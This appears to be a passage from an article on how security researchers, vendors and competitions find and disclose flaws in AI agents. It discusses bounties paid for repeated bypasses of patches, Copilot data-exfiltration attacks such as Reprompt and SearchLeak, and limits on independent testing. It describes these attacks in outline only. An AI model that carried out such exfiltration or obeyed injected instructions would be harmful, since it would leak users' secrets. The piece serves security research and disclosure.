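Meged, who found the Novee flaws, received bounties from Anthropic in each round of reports. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic was right to pay and had treated him well, but that a bounty rewards one specific bug. When the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of a design in different ways, each payment suggests that the vendor considers the matter closed even though the underlying weakness remains. He prefers how Google handled Gemini CLI, because Google announced an "Update to the Trust Model" in its advisory and so presented the problem as one of design.

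The case for paying researchers for each bypass is that every patch removes a working attack. Meged acknowledges that each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole and that the fixes weren't lazy. A vendor may need months to redesign a harness, and its customers are exposed in the meantime. Refusing to pay for individual bypasses would also give researchers less reason to report them.

The patches did not clearly make attacks more difficult. Meged says the attacks became harder to detect in each round, which doesn't mean they became harder to carry out. His last one recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving logs. He doesn't say how long each bypass took to find, so it is unclear whether the patches made each new one much slower to find or the vendor was mainly paying for a list of examples.

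A vendor can pay for a bug and still keep the underlying design problem open, for example by grouping related bypasses under one public entry and closing it only when a redesign stops them all. The payment itself does no harm, but Meged's complaint is fair when a company does nothing more after paying.

### Who looks for flaws, and where

A $100 bounty doesn't cover the cost of finding a critical flaw, so people with another reason to look do much of the work. Varonis sells software that finds and restricts excessive access to company data, Tenable sells vulnerability scanning, and Zenity sells security for AI agents. Novee sells automated penetration testing, so Meged's conclusion that new holes keep appearing also supports the case for repeated testing. These commercial interests don't make the findings false. Microsoft accepted Varonis's report and Anthropic paid for Meged's, and neither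 company had a reason to invent flaws in its own product.

Commercial interest probably has more effect on which products researchers choose. Varonis had already used the same one-click technique against Copilot Personal in an attack called Reprompt, which it reported in August 2025 and Microsoft patched in January 2026. Aim and Zenity chose Microsoft 365 Copilot too. A flaw in software that many potential customers use attracts more attention than one in a specialised SOC agent. General coding agents are also cheap to obtain, while testing a SOC agent realistically requires a licence and a network full of logs.

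Commercial interest also affects how flaws are presented. Varonis's headline said it had turned Copilot into a "Data Exfiltration Weapon", though the attack instructions it published extracted the title of one email. CVE-2026-26164, which Microsoft scored a full point higher in severity than SearchLeak, has only a number and a generic title in its public record. Companies with something to sell aren't the only source of memorable names, as Friendly Fire came from a research institute and LogJack from a single researcher.

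Vendors' own staff can see the code and the records of real use, so they can find flaws that outsiders can't. They also decide what to publish. Academics and institutes have fewer products to promote, but some have ties to industry. For example, Shah works at Amazon, which competes with two of the companies whose guardrails missed his attacks. He says the study was independent of his job, and he published the test texts and the harness so others can check the results.

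Competitions also uncover flaws. Trend Micro, a security vendor, reports on AI targets at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest held at the OffensiveCon conference in 2026. Its account mentions Ollama, which runs models, ChromaDB, which stores data for them, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit. A successful attack on these could give access to the underlying machine. Contestants have to show a working attack, so the results are more reliable than written claims, but the organisers choose the targets.

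### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough access to models can repeat the LogJack tests, and a Splunk customer who still has an old version of the AI Toolkit can use an isolated system to check a flaw in that version. Nobody outside Microsoft can now reproduce SearchLeak, but the evidence for it is still good because the finder and Microsoft agree that the flaw was real. Evidence is weaker when the finder and the vendor disagree, as with GrafanaGhost, or when a vendor publishes only its own detection rate.

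Contracts can also limit testing, because permission to use a product doesn't necessarily include permission to attack it or publish the results. Disclosure policies may address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, 2026) includes safe harbours, prohibited actions and restrictions on who may take part among the terms to compare across AI vendors' policies.

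In 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, which tested security software, to stop it from publishing results for the Falcon platform, arguing partly that the test had breached CrowdStrike's terms. The court refused to block publication, and the companies settled in 2019. The case predates today's AI agents and doesn't establish what their licences allow. Before buying, a customer who wants an independent test should get written permission to attack the agent and publish the results.
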